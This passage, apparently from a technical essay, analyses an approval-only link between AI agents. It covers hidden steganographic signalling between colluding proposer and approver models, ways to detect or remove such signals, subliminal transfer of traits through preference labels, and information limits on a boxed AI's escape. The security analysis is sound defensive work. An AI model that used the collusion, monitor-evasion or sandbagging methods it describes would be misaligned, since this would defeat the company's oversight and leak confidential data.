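Fields remove most opportunities for persuasion, but they can still contain false information. A field that reads "goods received: yes" shows only what someone entered, so the approver should check the delivery in the company's own records, which the supplier can't edit. Where no such record exists, combining several sources can help. Jacob and colleagues' shopping agent reduces each product review to two scores from 0 to 10 and uses the medians. One dishonest review usually has little effect, though someone who wrote more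 than half of the reviews could set the result. The scores also omit details, such as which part of the product broke.

A third option is to remove the proposer's explanations and show the approver only the action. Chrome's critic model, for example, sees only metadata about each planned action. The judge in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* checks a proposed output against protected records but never sees the conversation that led to it. The software calls the judge automatically when needed, so the agent can't skip the check. This defence limited leaks to 0–3.3% of protected items and completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best alternative. An adversary can still influence the output that the judge reads, but has much less opportunity to persuade it.

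Without explanations, the approver will sometimes reject good payments. If a bill is twice the usual size because the company ordered twice as much, the proposer's note may be the quickest way to find that out. An approver that can't read the note needs access to the order, or has to reject the payment.

The agent can also ask the user for missing information. COBRA did this in 20 of 22 cases where a request lacked an important value that only untrusted content could supply.

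In another test with 11 tasks, a simulated user supplied the value that COBRA requested. The agent completed 10 of the tasks when the records were unaltered, and no attack succeeded when an attacker had altered them. When the user instead told the agent to rely on the record already on file, it stopped safely every time and so completed none of the tasks. For the company, the equivalent is to have an employee confirm each new bank account by calling a number that didn't come from the invoice.

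## Hidden signals between cooperating components

An outsider who wants a false approval has to mislead the approver. If the proposer and approver are working together, they only have to exchange information without the company noticing, even though the company can read every draft and verdict.

Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, described this situation in 1983 as the prisoners' problem. Two accomplices in separate cells can write to each other only through the warden's agents. The warden insists on reading everything, but he allows the letters because he hopes to deceive the prisoners with a forged one. The prisoners accept his terms as long as they can check that each letter is genuine. They then hide their escape plan in the part of the letter that proves who wrote it.

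The idea came from arms control. Simmons (1998), in *The history of subliminal channels*, recounts that in 1978 the US was considering a way to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Each message needed a digital signature that the Soviet Union could verify and the US couldn't forge. ScienceBlogs' *The mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) describes each silo's answer as "missile" or "no missile", plus a checksum from a Soviet-built module. Simmons realised that the checksum could carry extra information. Ten hidden bits can identify one silo in 1,000, so a channel meant only to authenticate a one-bit answer could have revealed which silos held missiles. ScienceBlogs reports doubts about some of the background, including which missile the plan concerned.

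Inspecting the messages doesn't prevent hidden signals, as Simmons (1985) shows with a simple case in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*. Suppose every message has two valid encrypted forms. The inspector decrypts whichever one arrives, finds the message he expected, and forwards it. The receiver also checks which form it was and so learns one more bit. Simmons called this a subliminal channel. In his first version, each hidden bit used up one bit of the authentication. Some later signature schemes had spare bits, so the hidden message could be as long as the open one.

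A company might well ask its approver to sign each verdict so that auditors can prove who approved what. According to Simmons, by 1998 the most popular signature schemes could hide a couple of hundred bits in each signature. A signed yes could then carry about 200 times as much information as the designers intended. To prevent this, a separate trusted program should sign the verdicts after the approver returns them.

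### Discretionary verdicts

Steganography means hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one so that an observer does not notice it. The sender needs several acceptable messages to choose from, and the receiver needs to know what each choice means.

Most verdicts leave the approver no choice, because one of the two answers would clearly be wrong. A verdict is discretionary if either answer would be defensible, as with an invoice that is somewhat higher than usual but has a plausible explanation. If 8% of 1,000 verdicts are discretionary, the approver can use those 80 to send 80 bits, enough for four 20-bit balances. An auditor who reviewed all 1,000 verdicts would find every one defensible.

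A cooperating proposer can also raise the 8% by writing more borderline drafts, and can place them at agreed points so that it knows which verdicts to read. Even without such an agreement, the approver could send nearly 80 bits if it saw a large batch of drafts before answering. Coding theorists solved the same problem for computer memory with stuck cells. They showed that a writer who knows which cells are stuck can use nearly all the others, even if the reader doesn't know.

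The overall pattern of verdicts might still look suspicious. Suppose an honest approver would accept 70% of the close calls, or about 56 of the 80. An approver that used them to send random-looking bits would accept only about 40, almost four standard deviations below that. But it could instead use a code that produces approvals 70% of the time. Each close call would then carry about 0.88 bit, so the total would fall only from 80 bits to about 70.

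### What cryptographers have proved

The computer scientist Christian Cachin turned this kind of matching into a formal definition of security. As Quanta Magazine explains, he treated ordinary messages and messages with hidden content as two probability distributions and measured the difference between them. If the difference is zero, the steganography is perfectly secure, which means that an observer who sees only the messages can't detect the hidden content with any amount of computing power.

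A sender can match a distribution exactly only if it knows the distribution. Scientific American notes that human writing isn't predictable enough for this, but AI systems generate text by better-defined rules. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues used this fact to build a perfectly secure scheme for two parties who share a secret key. *Secret Collusion*, an account of that work, specifies that the scheme defeats any passive eavesdropper, one who reads the messages but doesn't change them.

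*Undetectable Steganography for Language Models* (Zamir, 2024) shows how to hide any chosen message in a language model's response without reducing the quality of the text. Extracting the message requires a secret key, and nobody without the key can distinguish the response from an ordinary one.

Two agents may not even need to start with a shared secret. In *Undetectable Conversations Between AI Agents via Pseudorandom Noise-Resilient Key Exchange*, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2026) prove that agents belonging to different organisations can agree on a key during an apparently normal conversation, as long as their messages contain enough entropy.

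These results are about conversations in general, and a stream of yes-or-no verdicts meets only some of their assumptions.

| Assumption | Does a stream of verdicts meet it? |
|---|---|
| The sender can choose among acceptable messages | Only for discretionary verdicts |
| Both ends share a key or code | The verdicts don't provide one, but earlier contact, free-text drafts or common model weights might |
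| The sender knows how honest messages are distributed | Roughly, if the approver can estimate how often it would normally say yes to such a draft |
| Messages have enough entropy to agree on a key | Only over a long run, because a verdict has at most one bit and a routine approval has almost none |
| The monitor only watches | Only if the company never changes or randomises a verdict |

The low entropy of the verdicts makes it hard for the two models to agree on a key. Free-text drafts have plenty of entropy, but both sides have to contribute to a key exchange. A common type of public key is 256 bits long. At 80 hidden bits per 1,000 verdicts, the approver would need at least 3,200 verdicts to send one, or 16 working days at 200 drafts a day. A limit of a few hundred verdicts would prevent this exchange, but two models that already share a code could still send hidden signals.

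### What language models can do in practice

The proofs show what is possible for agents that follow a suitable method. They don't show whether current models would find and use one, and the evidence on that has changed quickly. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) drew on tests from 2025 and called current models' abilities "nascent". Models in those tests could reason in simple codes when told to, but they did worse as the task became more complex.

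Training can produce hidden communication that nobody asked for. Mathew, Matthews and colleagues studied whether it emerges on its own in *Hidden in Plain Text*. Anwar and colleagues cite their work as an example of models developing hidden communication when trained against an overseer.

By September 2026, models were passing hidden signals without further training. *Despite Instructions* (2026) tested agents with fixed weights and no agreed code. In one setting, they could only choose among public summaries. In another, they wrote their own updates about a security incident, and several pairs there learned to pass on a confidential finding, although their instructions forbade it and a monitor read every message. Experience with a particular sender helped the receiver extract information it otherwise missed.

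Choosing among ready-made summaries is similar to an approver picking one of several drafts. An approval-only link also gives two models the repeated contact they would need to develop a code. The experiments don't show how quickly agents could learn through single yes-or-no answers, which carry much less information. But the company can't assume that two models have no code just because nobody gave them one.

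An employee could test for a code by posing as the proposer and checking whether the approver sends anything. Schroeder de Witt points out that such tests stop working once agents can authenticate each other. For example, an approver might signal only after receiving a draft whose wording proved that the real proposer wrote it.

### Detecting a signal by its usefulness

Looking for odd messages fails if the hidden messages look completely normal. Anwar and colleagues instead check whether a message helps its intended receiver more than it helps a sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code. Both models try the same task, once with the message and once without it.

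Write U for the best average score a model can achieve, Y for the correct answer, X for what the model already has, and Z for the message. The usable information in the message is the improvement in the score:

I = U(Y | X, Z) − U(Y | X).

The steganographic gap is the receiver's improvement minus the sentinel's:

Δ = I_receiver − I_sentinel.

A positive gap means the message contains something the receiver can use and the sentinel can't. Dividing the gap by the receiver's improvement normalises it to a maximum of 1.

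Suppose the company asks both models whether the company's balance is above €500,000, and each would be right half the time by guessing. After reading the log of drafts and verdicts, the proposer is right 95% of the time and the sentinel 55%. The log therefore improves the proposer's accuracy by 45 percentage points and the sentinel's by 5, a gap of 40 points. Dividing this by the proposer's improvement gives a normalised gap of 0.89. Even a single hidden bit can produce a large gap if it indicates the answer.

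Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on models trained to solve coin-flip puzzles in code words, such as "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. The normalised gap was 0.92 when the receiver used four code words and the sentinel had learned none of them. It fell to 0.29 when the sentinel had learned two, and to about zero when both models were the same. The gap also shrank when the sentinel had more time to reason, because it worked out the code more often.

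The method suits verdicts well, because the company can replay a log to several models without paying any bills. But it detects only hidden signals, not all leaks. In the earlier search for the company's balance, anyone could work out the answer from the log. The log would help the sentinel as much as the proposer, so the gap would be zero despite a leak of 20 bits. The company would still need to limit the number of verdicts.

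Choosing a sentinel is also difficult. If the code comes from weights that the two models share, another copy of the same model might also be able to decode it, which would hide the gap. In a test with a version of GPT-4.1 trained to write in a cipher, sentinels based on GPT-4.1 showed smaller gaps than those based on GPT-5. Anwar and colleagues suggest that models from one family may partly decode each other's messages, but say that GPT-5's stricter safeguards could also explain the difference. A sentinel from another family avoids this problem, but it may do worse because it is less capable. Anwar and colleagues recommend comparing several sentinels of different ability.

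A proposer could also defeat the test by deliberately answering badly, or by saving the information and using it months later. The test will also find nothing if the company asks about its balance while the approver is leaking the payroll.

### Taking away the approver's choices

If the company can't reliably detect a signal, it can try to remove the choices that carry it. The fixed rule that corresponds to Lampson's masking does this most directly, by leaving the approver no discretion over its verdicts. The drawback is that unusual but legitimate bills have to go to an employee or get rejected.

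When a question is too hard for a simple rule to decide, a small program can check a proof of the answer instead. AI safety researchers have discussed a boxed oracle that works this way. A powerful AI inside the box tries to prove an answer, and only the result of the check leaves the box. The output is either a predetermined bit or nothing. The bit is predetermined because the question has one correct answer and the checker won't accept a false one.

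These bits can add up to something useful, such as a design that meets a formal specification, which people can request one bit at a time. Each question must still have only one correct answer, such as the next bit of the first valid design in alphabetical order. If the question allowed any valid design, the AI could hide information in its choice.

The AI can still withhold a proof. If it can prove all 1,000 answers, it can send up to 1,000 bits by answering some questions and staying silent on others. People outside may not be able to tell deliberate silence from honest failure. They could limit these signals by shutting the box permanently at the first silence. The AI could then choose only when to stop, which gives 1,001 possibilities, or about 10 bits in total. But one honest failure would also shut down the system.

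On the payments link, a checker would stop the approver from passing a draft that breaks the formal policy, but the approver could still signal by rejecting good drafts. The checker therefore protects integrity more than confidentiality.

An independent party could also recompute the verdicts. By running the same model on the same inputs with the same random numbers, it can tell whether someone has altered a verdict or replaced the model. It can't detect a signal that the model itself produces, because the second run will produce the same signal. A different model wouldn't have this problem, but two honest models may well disagree on close calls, so a disagreement there proves little. Schroeder de Witt gives a more general reason why such signals are hard to detect. Training can lead agents to any of many equally good conventions, and an outsider who can't rerun the training can verify little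 beyond whether their choices are acceptable.

The company could also let a trusted program decide borderline drafts by coin toss. This works only if the approver doesn't decide which drafts are borderline. Otherwise the approver could label a borderline draft a clear yes or a clear no and signal as before.

Suppose the company instead uses two approvers and tosses the coin whenever they disagree. If the second approver is honest and predictable, the first can still signal by choosing whether to disagree. Agreement gives the expected verdict, while disagreement changes it half the time. This noisy channel can carry about 0.32 bit per verdict, so 80 close calls could carry at most about 26 bits instead of 80. Tossing a coin would also let some doubtful payments through, which the company could avoid by sending every disagreement to an employee instead.

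### Rewriting the proposals

None of these remedies limits what the proposer can hide in its drafts, especially in a free-text reference line. Canonical rewriting reduces how much it can hide by converting every draft to a standard form, so that drafts with the same meaning come out identical. Software can put fields in a fixed order, remove invisible characters and replace synonyms with one standard word, but it can't remove information that is part of the meaning. If the proposer can choose the cents in an amount, it can still send log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, per draft. To prevent this, the company would also have to check the amount against the invoice.

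A language model can rewrite text more thoroughly by paraphrasing it, but Anwar and colleagues note that some hidden codes survive this. They had more success with a small model trained to reduce the steganographic gap. On the coin-flip puzzles, this model made the coded text useful to the sentinel too and nearly eliminated the gap.

*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) measures how well rewriting works across text, images and audio. Metere works for Enclawed, which sells the software he tested. The software examines everything an AI agent sends out, rewriting text, reducing the precision of images and filtering sounds that people can't hear.

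To test it, Metere wrote fifteen programs that hide random bits in the agent's output, each with a matching decoder. The residual capacity is the mutual information between the hidden bits and the bits the decoder recovers after the monitor has processed the output. He estimates it by counting how often each combination of hidden and recovered bit occurs.

Chance matches in a limited sample make this estimate slightly too high. Metere therefore subtracts a standard correction, (r − 1)(c − 1)/(2N ln 2), where r and c are the numbers of possible hidden and recovered values and N is the number of observations. He treats any negative result as zero. Calculating capacity from accuracy alone would be misleading, because a decoder that guessed blindly and got 48% right would appear to receive about 0.001 bit per guess.

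With every defence switched on, fourteen of the fifteen channels had a residual capacity of zero. The exception was the average brightness of an image, which the monitor can't fix at one value without ruining the picture. The monitor instead rounds the brightness to one of eight levels, so each image can still carry up to three bits.

The default settings are much weaker, reducing the capacity of the text channels by only 60.2% on average, because they log some suspicious patterns without removing them. Messages hidden in spacing, punctuation, synonyms and blocks of encoded data all got through in full. The timing channel also closed only under the strictest setting, which releases messages at a fixed pace. Rounding the send times left about a fifth of that channel's capacity.

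The zeros apply only to the programs that Metere wrote, and someone without a stake in the product might have written programs that were harder to stop. He ran each text program 20 times per setting. He did not measure the monitor's most thorough text defence, a language model that rephrases each message, because its output varies from run to run. The correction can also hide small leaks. With 1,000 observations of a yes-or-no channel, it subtracts about 0.0007 bit, more than twice the leak from a timing channel that lets an observer guess correctly 51% of the time.

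Metere's monitor would do little to remove hidden signals from the verdicts, since a bare yes has no spacing or synonyms to rewrite. But the company could use his measurement on its own link. It could instruct a copy of the approver to encode random bits in its verdicts on close calls, give a copy of the proposer the code, and measure how many bits get through with each remedy in place. Metere concedes that no monitor can reduce that number to zero, because an agent can always convey one bit by choosing whether to send a message.

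## Passing on preferences when verdicts are used for training

If developers train the proposer on the approver's verdicts, each verdict changes the proposer as well as deciding what happens to one draft. Training adjusts the proposer's weights slightly after each verdict, making drafts like the approved ones more likely and drafts like the rejected ones less likely. These adjustments last, and they can affect how the model behaves on unrelated tasks. The approver can pass on its preferences this way even if it isn't trying to signal anything.

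The limit of one bit per verdict still holds, but the company's approver gives 50,000 verdicts a year, enough for a slight bias to add up. Suppose two kinds of draft are equally good, but an approver comparing one of each picks the first kind 51% of the time. In 100 comparisons, it picks the first kind about two more times than the second. Nobody would notice, because chance alone typically produces a gap of about ten. In 40,000 comparisons, the gap is about 800, while chance alone typically produces a gap of about 200.

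The bias may also have no visible connection to the drafts. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a model acquires another model's trait from training data that don't refer to it. They told a teacher model that it loved owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and discarded any output that contained anything besides numbers. A student model trained on the remaining lists often came to prefer owls too. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in a small open model, Qwen 2.5 7B.

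In that experiment, the teacher wrote the training data, and each list could carry hundreds of bits. An approver writes nothing that the proposer learns from, so its preferences could reach the proposer only through its verdicts.

### Labels from a judge that loves an animal

Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* by having the student write the numbers. The student and the judge, which acted as the approver, were separate copies of Qwen 2.5 7B. The student had no special instructions and wrote five continuations of each list. The judge was told that it loved cats, lions or pandas, and its preferences determined which continuations counted as best and worst.

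The judge didn't state these choices. The researchers calculated how likely it would have been to write each continuation c itself, with and without the instruction about the animal:

Δs(c) = log P(c | animal instruction) − log P(c | neutral instruction).

The continuation with the highest Δs became the preferred one, and the one with the lowest became the rejected one.

Subtracting the neutral score makes it much easier for the judge to pass on its preference. Suppose continuation A has a log-probability of −40.0 with the animal instruction and −40.5 without it, while B has −30.0 and −29.9. B is much more likely either way, so an ordinary score would favour it. But the difference, Δs, is +0.5 for A and −0.1 for B, so the judge prefers A, and the label reflects only the love of cats. A real approver judges the whole draft, and its other opinions would usually outweigh such a small difference.

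Each choice of a best and a worst from five options can also convey up to 4.3 bits, because there are 20 possible choices, though Magistrali and colleagues describe the labels as one bit per sample.

They trained students in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the student imitated up to 10,000 preferred continuations. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it learned from up to 30,000 pairs to make the preferred continuation more likely relative to the rejected one. They then asked each student, in 50 differently worded questions, to choose its favourite animal from a list of five.

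They also trained a control student with a neutral judge, and another student on the same pairs with the labels swapped. If the labels carry the preference, swapping them should shift the student's preference away from the animal. The table shows the DPO results as shifts relative to the control, on the researchers' own scale.

| Animal | Shift with normal labels | Shift with swapped labels | Questions on which the normal student liked the animal more than the swapped one did |
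|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +5.47 | −7.87 | 82% |
| Lion | +9.51 | −3.73 | 96% |
| Panda | +0.29 | −1.07 | 52% |

The labels worked as predicted for cats and lions but had almost no effect for pandas. Students trained on numbers written by an animal-loving teacher shifted by 6.52 for cats, 1.40 for lions and 4.64 for pandas. So the labels had a larger effect than the teacher's own text for lions, but a smaller one for cats and pandas. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred continuations had weaker effects, with gaps of 1.22 to 2.26 between the normal and swapped students.

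Repeating the process doesn't always strengthen the trait. In a second round, the trained students wrote new continuations, the judge labelled them, and training continued. With supervised fine-tuning, the gap between normal and swapped students grew for all three animals, for example from 2.26 to 3.72 for lions. With DPO, it shrank for all three, for example from 13.34 to 8.24 for cats.

Magistrali and colleagues also tried a judge closer to a real approver, which read two continuations and answered with one of two letters, so each label carried at most one bit. When the judge's preference came only from its instructions, the normal student liked the animal more than the swapped student did on 0% of the questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. Successful transfer would have put these figures above 50%. When the judge had also been trained to have the preference, the figures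 were 84% for lions and 62% for pandas, but only 2% for cats.

They interpret the first judge's results as a sign of robustness, but labels with no effect should give about 50%, not 0%. Either the labels pushed the student in the wrong direction, or the two training runs differed by chance. The reported margins of error cover only the sampling of 50 questions, so they can't show which explanation is right.

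### Learning from scores instead of labels

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, removed the judge's main advantage by not subtracting a neutral score. They used a common form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimization. The student writes eight attempts at each prompt, and the judge gives each one a score r, here the log-probability that it would have written the same text. The software compares each score with the average for the group:

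A = (r − average score) / standard deviation.

It then makes attempts with a positive A more likely and the others less likely. Each training run had 80 steps of 256 attempts, so the judge gave 20,480 scores per run.

The students were two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B. Each judge was a copy of the student's base model that was given a preference for an animal, through either instructions or earlier training. The students wrote either numbers or invented words, and text that broke the rules, for example by including the animal's name, got the lowest score in its group. Two students, two ways of creating the judge, two kinds of text and six pairs of animals made 48 combinations.

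Each student had a twin that started with the same weights and prompts but had a judge that preferred the other animal in the pair. Kim and Choi measured how far the twins' preferences had moved apart. They excluded two combinations because the student broke the writing rules too often. In 17 of the other 46, they found that the students had moved toward their own judges' animals. They used a false-discovery rate of 5%, so on average no more than about one in 20 such findings should be false.

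The effects were small. In these 17 combinations, the odds of naming one animal rather than the other differed between the twins by about 2% to 18%. Kim and Choi had 8 to 28 pairs of twins for each of the remaining combinations, so they can't rule out effects too small to detect there.

To check the cause, they had both judges score every attempt and trained both twins on the average of the two scores. This removed only the difference between the judges, which accounted for a few per cent of the variation in the reward. In the two combinations they tested, the students changed about as much overall as before, but the measure of transfer fell from 0.073 to −0.034 and from 0.089 to 0.004. This is strong evidence that the difference between the judges carried the trait, although each test used only eight pairs of twins.

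These scores carry much more information than approve-or-reject verdicts. In two combinations, Kim and Choi replaced the scores with ranks from worst to best and found no detectable change in transfer. But eight attempts can be ranked in 40,320 possible orders, so even a ranking can carry up to 15.3 bits, while eight yes-or-no verdicts can carry at most 8. An approver that usually says yes would also teach the student less often. If it approved each attempt independently 95% of the time, it would approve all eight in about two-thirds of the groups. Every attempt in such a group would have the same score, so the student would learn nothing from it.

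### The four stages of transfer

Kim and Choi divide the process into four stages, any of which can fail.

| Stage | What has to happen | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Emission | The trait changes how the judge scores the student's text | Present in 45 of 46 combinations |
| Absorption | The judge favours text that, when the student learns it, also strengthens the trait | Varied widely, and sometimes pointed away from the judge's animal |
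| Transfer | The effect builds up over the whole training run | Established in 17 combinations, with one more just above the 5% threshold |
| Behaviour | The student's answers change | Hints in a few combinations, but no change in the animal it chose survived correction for multiple tests |

The judges' verdicts depended on incidental features of the text. Judges of invented words favoured letters from their animal's name. Judges of number lists favoured larger or smaller numbers depending on which animal their instructions named. Changing "You love" to "You hate" left most of these number preferences in place, so they came largely from the animal's name rather than from the judge's attitude to it. An approver could therefore influence a student through a word in the approver's instructions that has nothing to do with the approver's goals.

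For absorption, Kim and Choi approximate the change in the student's preference after one training step as

ΔB ≈ η Σ A(c) k(c),

where η is the learning rate, A(c) is the standardised score for text c, and k(c) measures how much making that text more likely also strengthens the preference. Suppose the judge favours large numbers. If learning to write large numbers also happens to make the student like elephants more, A and k tend to have the same sign and the preference grows. If it makes the student like elephants less, the student moves away from them, even though the judge loves elephants.

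The formula describes only the first step well. As the student learns, it writes different text, which can change or reverse the direction of the push.

### Rudeness, sycophancy and misalignment

A preference for elephants is harmless, so Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with judges that preferred being rude, harsh or persuasive. The judges for the students' twins preferred being polite, gentle or neutral. The students still wrote only invented words or numbers. The experiment covered 12 combinations, with 40 pairs of twins in each.

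By the end of training, six combinations showed an established effect. In four, the student moved toward its judge's disposition, and in two it moved away. The largest effect was for harshness in the Qwen student. The choices implied by the students' answer probabilities never moved more than one percentage point in the judge's direction. This shows that a judge's scores can shift a student's manner slightly, but not that they can pass on a goal such as deceiving the company.

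Experiments with ordinary text found larger effects. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) start from existing pairs of answers with preference labels. For each pair, they measure how much an instruction such as "respond in Spanish" strengthens a model's preference for the favoured answer. Most pairs have nothing to do with the instruction, but many correlate with it very weakly and positively. Selecting the highest-scoring pairs adds up these correlations, and a student trained on them responds in Spanish even though the data contain no Spanish.

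In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) used this method to select 25,000 of 740,000 pairs. The judge was a small model instructed to be either extremely sycophantic or evil. Training on the selected pairs strengthened the chosen trait in student models, including ones unrelated to the judge.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to an approval-only link that passes on a harmful trait. The judge in effect gave a yes or no to each of 740,000 pairs, and a selection of that size can carry about 158,000 bits. But the method again subtracts a neutral score, which an ordinary approver wouldn't do.

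Developers can also pass on a trait by accident. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied the training data of an open model, OLMo 3 7B. In much of the data, the preferred answers came from a large model and the rejected ones from a much smaller model. The large model was over 20 times as likely to abandon a correct answer when a user objected. The answers looked neutral, but after training on them, OLMo gave in 35% of the time. The "preferred" and "rejected" labels weren't the only channel, since the two source models wrote the text. But swapping the labels, a single decision applied to every pair, reduced the rate to 0.6%.

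### Choosing a different base model for the approver

In Kim and Choi's experiments, transfer depended on the judge and student having the same base model. They detected no transfer in any of the 46 combinations with judges from the other model family, or in 16 tests with larger judges, including some from the student's own family. These judges' scores still reflected their animal preferences, but they favoured different pieces of text, which didn't push the student in the same direction.

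A company that trains its proposer on verdicts should therefore use an approver with a different base model. This doesn't guarantee safety, since Hu and colleagues' selected pairs affected unrelated students. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports that numbers written by a teacher can also affect unrelated students. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than any of the control students. When one was a Pythia model and the other an OLMo model, 14% did, and the typical effect among them was 2.5 percentage points instead of 35.3.

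### Comparing students and limiting labels

One way to test for a transferred trait is to train two copies of the proposer from the same starting point, one on the approver's verdicts and one on verdicts from an approver without the suspected trait. Comparing the proposer before and after training isn't enough, because in Kim and Choi's experiments the changes shared by both copies varied 1.4 to 8.5 times as much as the part due to the trait. A single pair may not be enough either, since each of the 17 established findings needed at least 16 pairs. Training that many pairs is feasible for a small model but very expensive for a large one. Swapping the labels is a poor substitute outside the laboratory, because it would also teach the proposer to write bad payments.

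The company can also limit how many labels the proposer learns from each approver, but nobody has established a safe number. Blank and colleagues needed at least 75,000 pairs to reproduce the full rise in sycophancy, while Kim and Choi detected small effects after about 20,000 scores. Richer feedback requires fewer examples. When the teacher in Tang and colleagues' experiments supplied its probabilities for every possible next token, a few hundred distinct texts, each used several times, produced about 90% of the effect of 20,000 distinct texts.

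A cap of 1,000 yes-or-no verdicts is far fewer than the label experiments used, though nobody has tested whether it would prevent transfer. The cap should count distinct drafts, because Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that new examples strengthened transfer from a teacher's text, while repeating a small set didn't have the same effect.

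Developers often also penalise a student for moving too far from its starting point. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues, 2026) describes a penalty that was strong early in training and then faded. When students trained on number lists written by a teacher, this penalty reduced the average rise in the trait's probability from 3.0 to 0.2 percentage points.

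Feng and colleagues found that several other penalties had the opposite effect, though for each setting they reported the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer. In one of their tests, which used pairs chosen by Aden-Ali and colleagues' method, holding the student closer to its starting point strengthened the trait. Kim and Choi's students also acquired traits despite a penalty of this kind. The company shouldn't rely on such a penalty without first testing it on its own verdicts.

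### Measuring before training

Developers can measure emission and absorption before training starts, which can give them some warning. In the tests with rude, harsh and persuasive judges, the three combinations with the weakest absorption never showed transfer. The other nine all began to move in the predicted direction, but two later reversed. But among the animal combinations, the one with the strongest absorption showed no detectable transfer. The measurements require the approver's scores and access to the proposer's weights, which a company that rents its models usually can't get.

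Reading the training data is easier but less reliable. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, asked machine-learning researchers to predict what trait a set of example answers would produce in a model trained on them. They were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 86% for a leading language model. Approve-or-reject labels would probably be harder to judge, because each one looks reasonable on its own. Blank and colleagues used an established method to find and remove the 60,000 most suspicious pairs from their data, but the sycophancy didn't fall.

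Hu and colleagues instead look at all the labels together. They search for a written instruction that makes a model agree with the labels as closely as possible. For pairs chosen by the evil judge, one recovered instruction began "Imagine you're a malevolent AI". For randomly chosen pairs, the instructions were almost always generic.

The company could run this search on its log of verdicts before using them for training, with an open model in place of the proposer if necessary. It would first have to turn the verdicts into pairs, for example by matching each approved draft with a similar rejected one. If the search found a suspicious instruction, the company would have good reason to discard the verdicts. Finding a harmless one would be weaker evidence that they are safe to use, because Hu and colleagues tested the method only on data built to contain a trait, and a single instruction may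 capture only the strongest effect.

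## How much harm or influence a few bits can carry

Even if the company limits the number of verdicts and fixes their timing, a few bits may be enough to ruin it. Suppose the approver holds a 20-bit record on the company's finances. Nineteen of the bits cover routine matters, such as payment terms and discounts, and nobody could do much with them. The last bit shows whether the company can pay its staff this month. If suppliers found out that it couldn't, they would all demand cash in advance and the company would fail. A single verdict can reveal that last bit, and so do almost as much harm as leaking the whole record.

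The share can be even smaller. If the company runs short in only one month in a hundred, whether it runs short in a given month has an entropy of 0.08 bit, about 0.4% of the information in the record. In a month when it does run short, the leak still does the same damage.

### The argument that information limits control

The best argument that a limit on bits does limit consequences comes from control theory, which studies how devices such as thermostats steer a system toward a chosen state. Steering makes the system's final state less uncertain, so it reduces entropy. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, compared controllers that observe the system with controllers that act blindly, like a heater on a timer. They concluded that each bit a controller gathers can reduce the system's entropy by at most one bit more than blind control could:

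ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open^max + I(X;C).

X is the state of the system before the controller acts, and C is the action the controller chooses. ΔH_closed is the resulting fall in entropy, and I(X;C) is the information the controller has gathered about the state. ΔH_open^max is the largest fall in entropy that any fixed action could produce, under any probability distribution of starting states.

Their example works like a switch that is equally likely to be on or off. The controller can either flip it or leave it alone. A controller that can't see the switch can't make its final position any more predictable. One that looks first can flip the switch only when it is on, so it always ends up off. The controller has then gathered one bit of information and removed one bit of entropy. If its sensor is wrong one time in ten, it gathers only 0.53 bit and removes the same amount of entropy.

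Some AI safety researchers have used this result to argue for restricting what a boxed AI can learn, as well as what it can say. They assume that escaping would take some minimum amount of information about the outside world. The AI has whatever it learned in training plus whatever it has observed since, minus what it has already used. By their reasoning, if that total stays below the minimum, the AI can't escape, however intelligent it is. An approval-only link would limit how fast the total grows, because each verdict adds at most one bit to what the proposer knows. That may not be enough, because a language model learns a great deal in training and nobody knows how much information an escape would take.

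### A password that unlocks a million bits

A sender can gain more bits of control than it observes. Suppose a channel can carry a million-bit message, but only if the sender also supplies a random 50-bit password. A sender who has to guess the password gets about a billionth of a bit through per attempt, on average, while one who knows it gets all million bits through.

Knowing one bit can greatly increase how much a sender can convey. Suppose that for each message, a channel accepts either only even numbers or only odd numbers, with equal probability. If the numbers are 1,000 binary digits long, a sender who knows which kind the channel will accept can convey 999 bits per message, compared with about 500 for a sender who doesn't.

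These examples don't contradict Touchette and Lloyd's inequality, because of how it defines blind control. Suppose the password lets its holder overwrite a million-bit file whose contents are random. The blind term, ΔH_open^max, is a maximum over every possible set of starting odds, including the case where the password is certain to be the one the controller types. In that case a blind controller could replace the whole file, so the blind term is already at least a million bits. Learning the password can therefore bring a gain of a million bits without breaking the inequality. Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, explain that the blind term can't be worked out from the actual starting odds alone. Their earlier summary, "at most one bit additional", is easy to read as a much stronger claim.

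Researchers who favour restricting inputs reply that a password is useful only because it gives access to further information, which the box would also block. This is a good answer if the password opens an archive for reading. But it doesn't address the first example, where the sender already has the million-bit message and only needs to get it out.

An approval-only link resembles that locked channel more than a sealed box. The proposer has already written the payment, including the 840 bits in its reference line, and approval sends all of it. The proposer can also use what it learns from each verdict in its next draft. The link would be more like a sealed box if the company shut the proposer down after each verdict and had someone else decide whether to pay.

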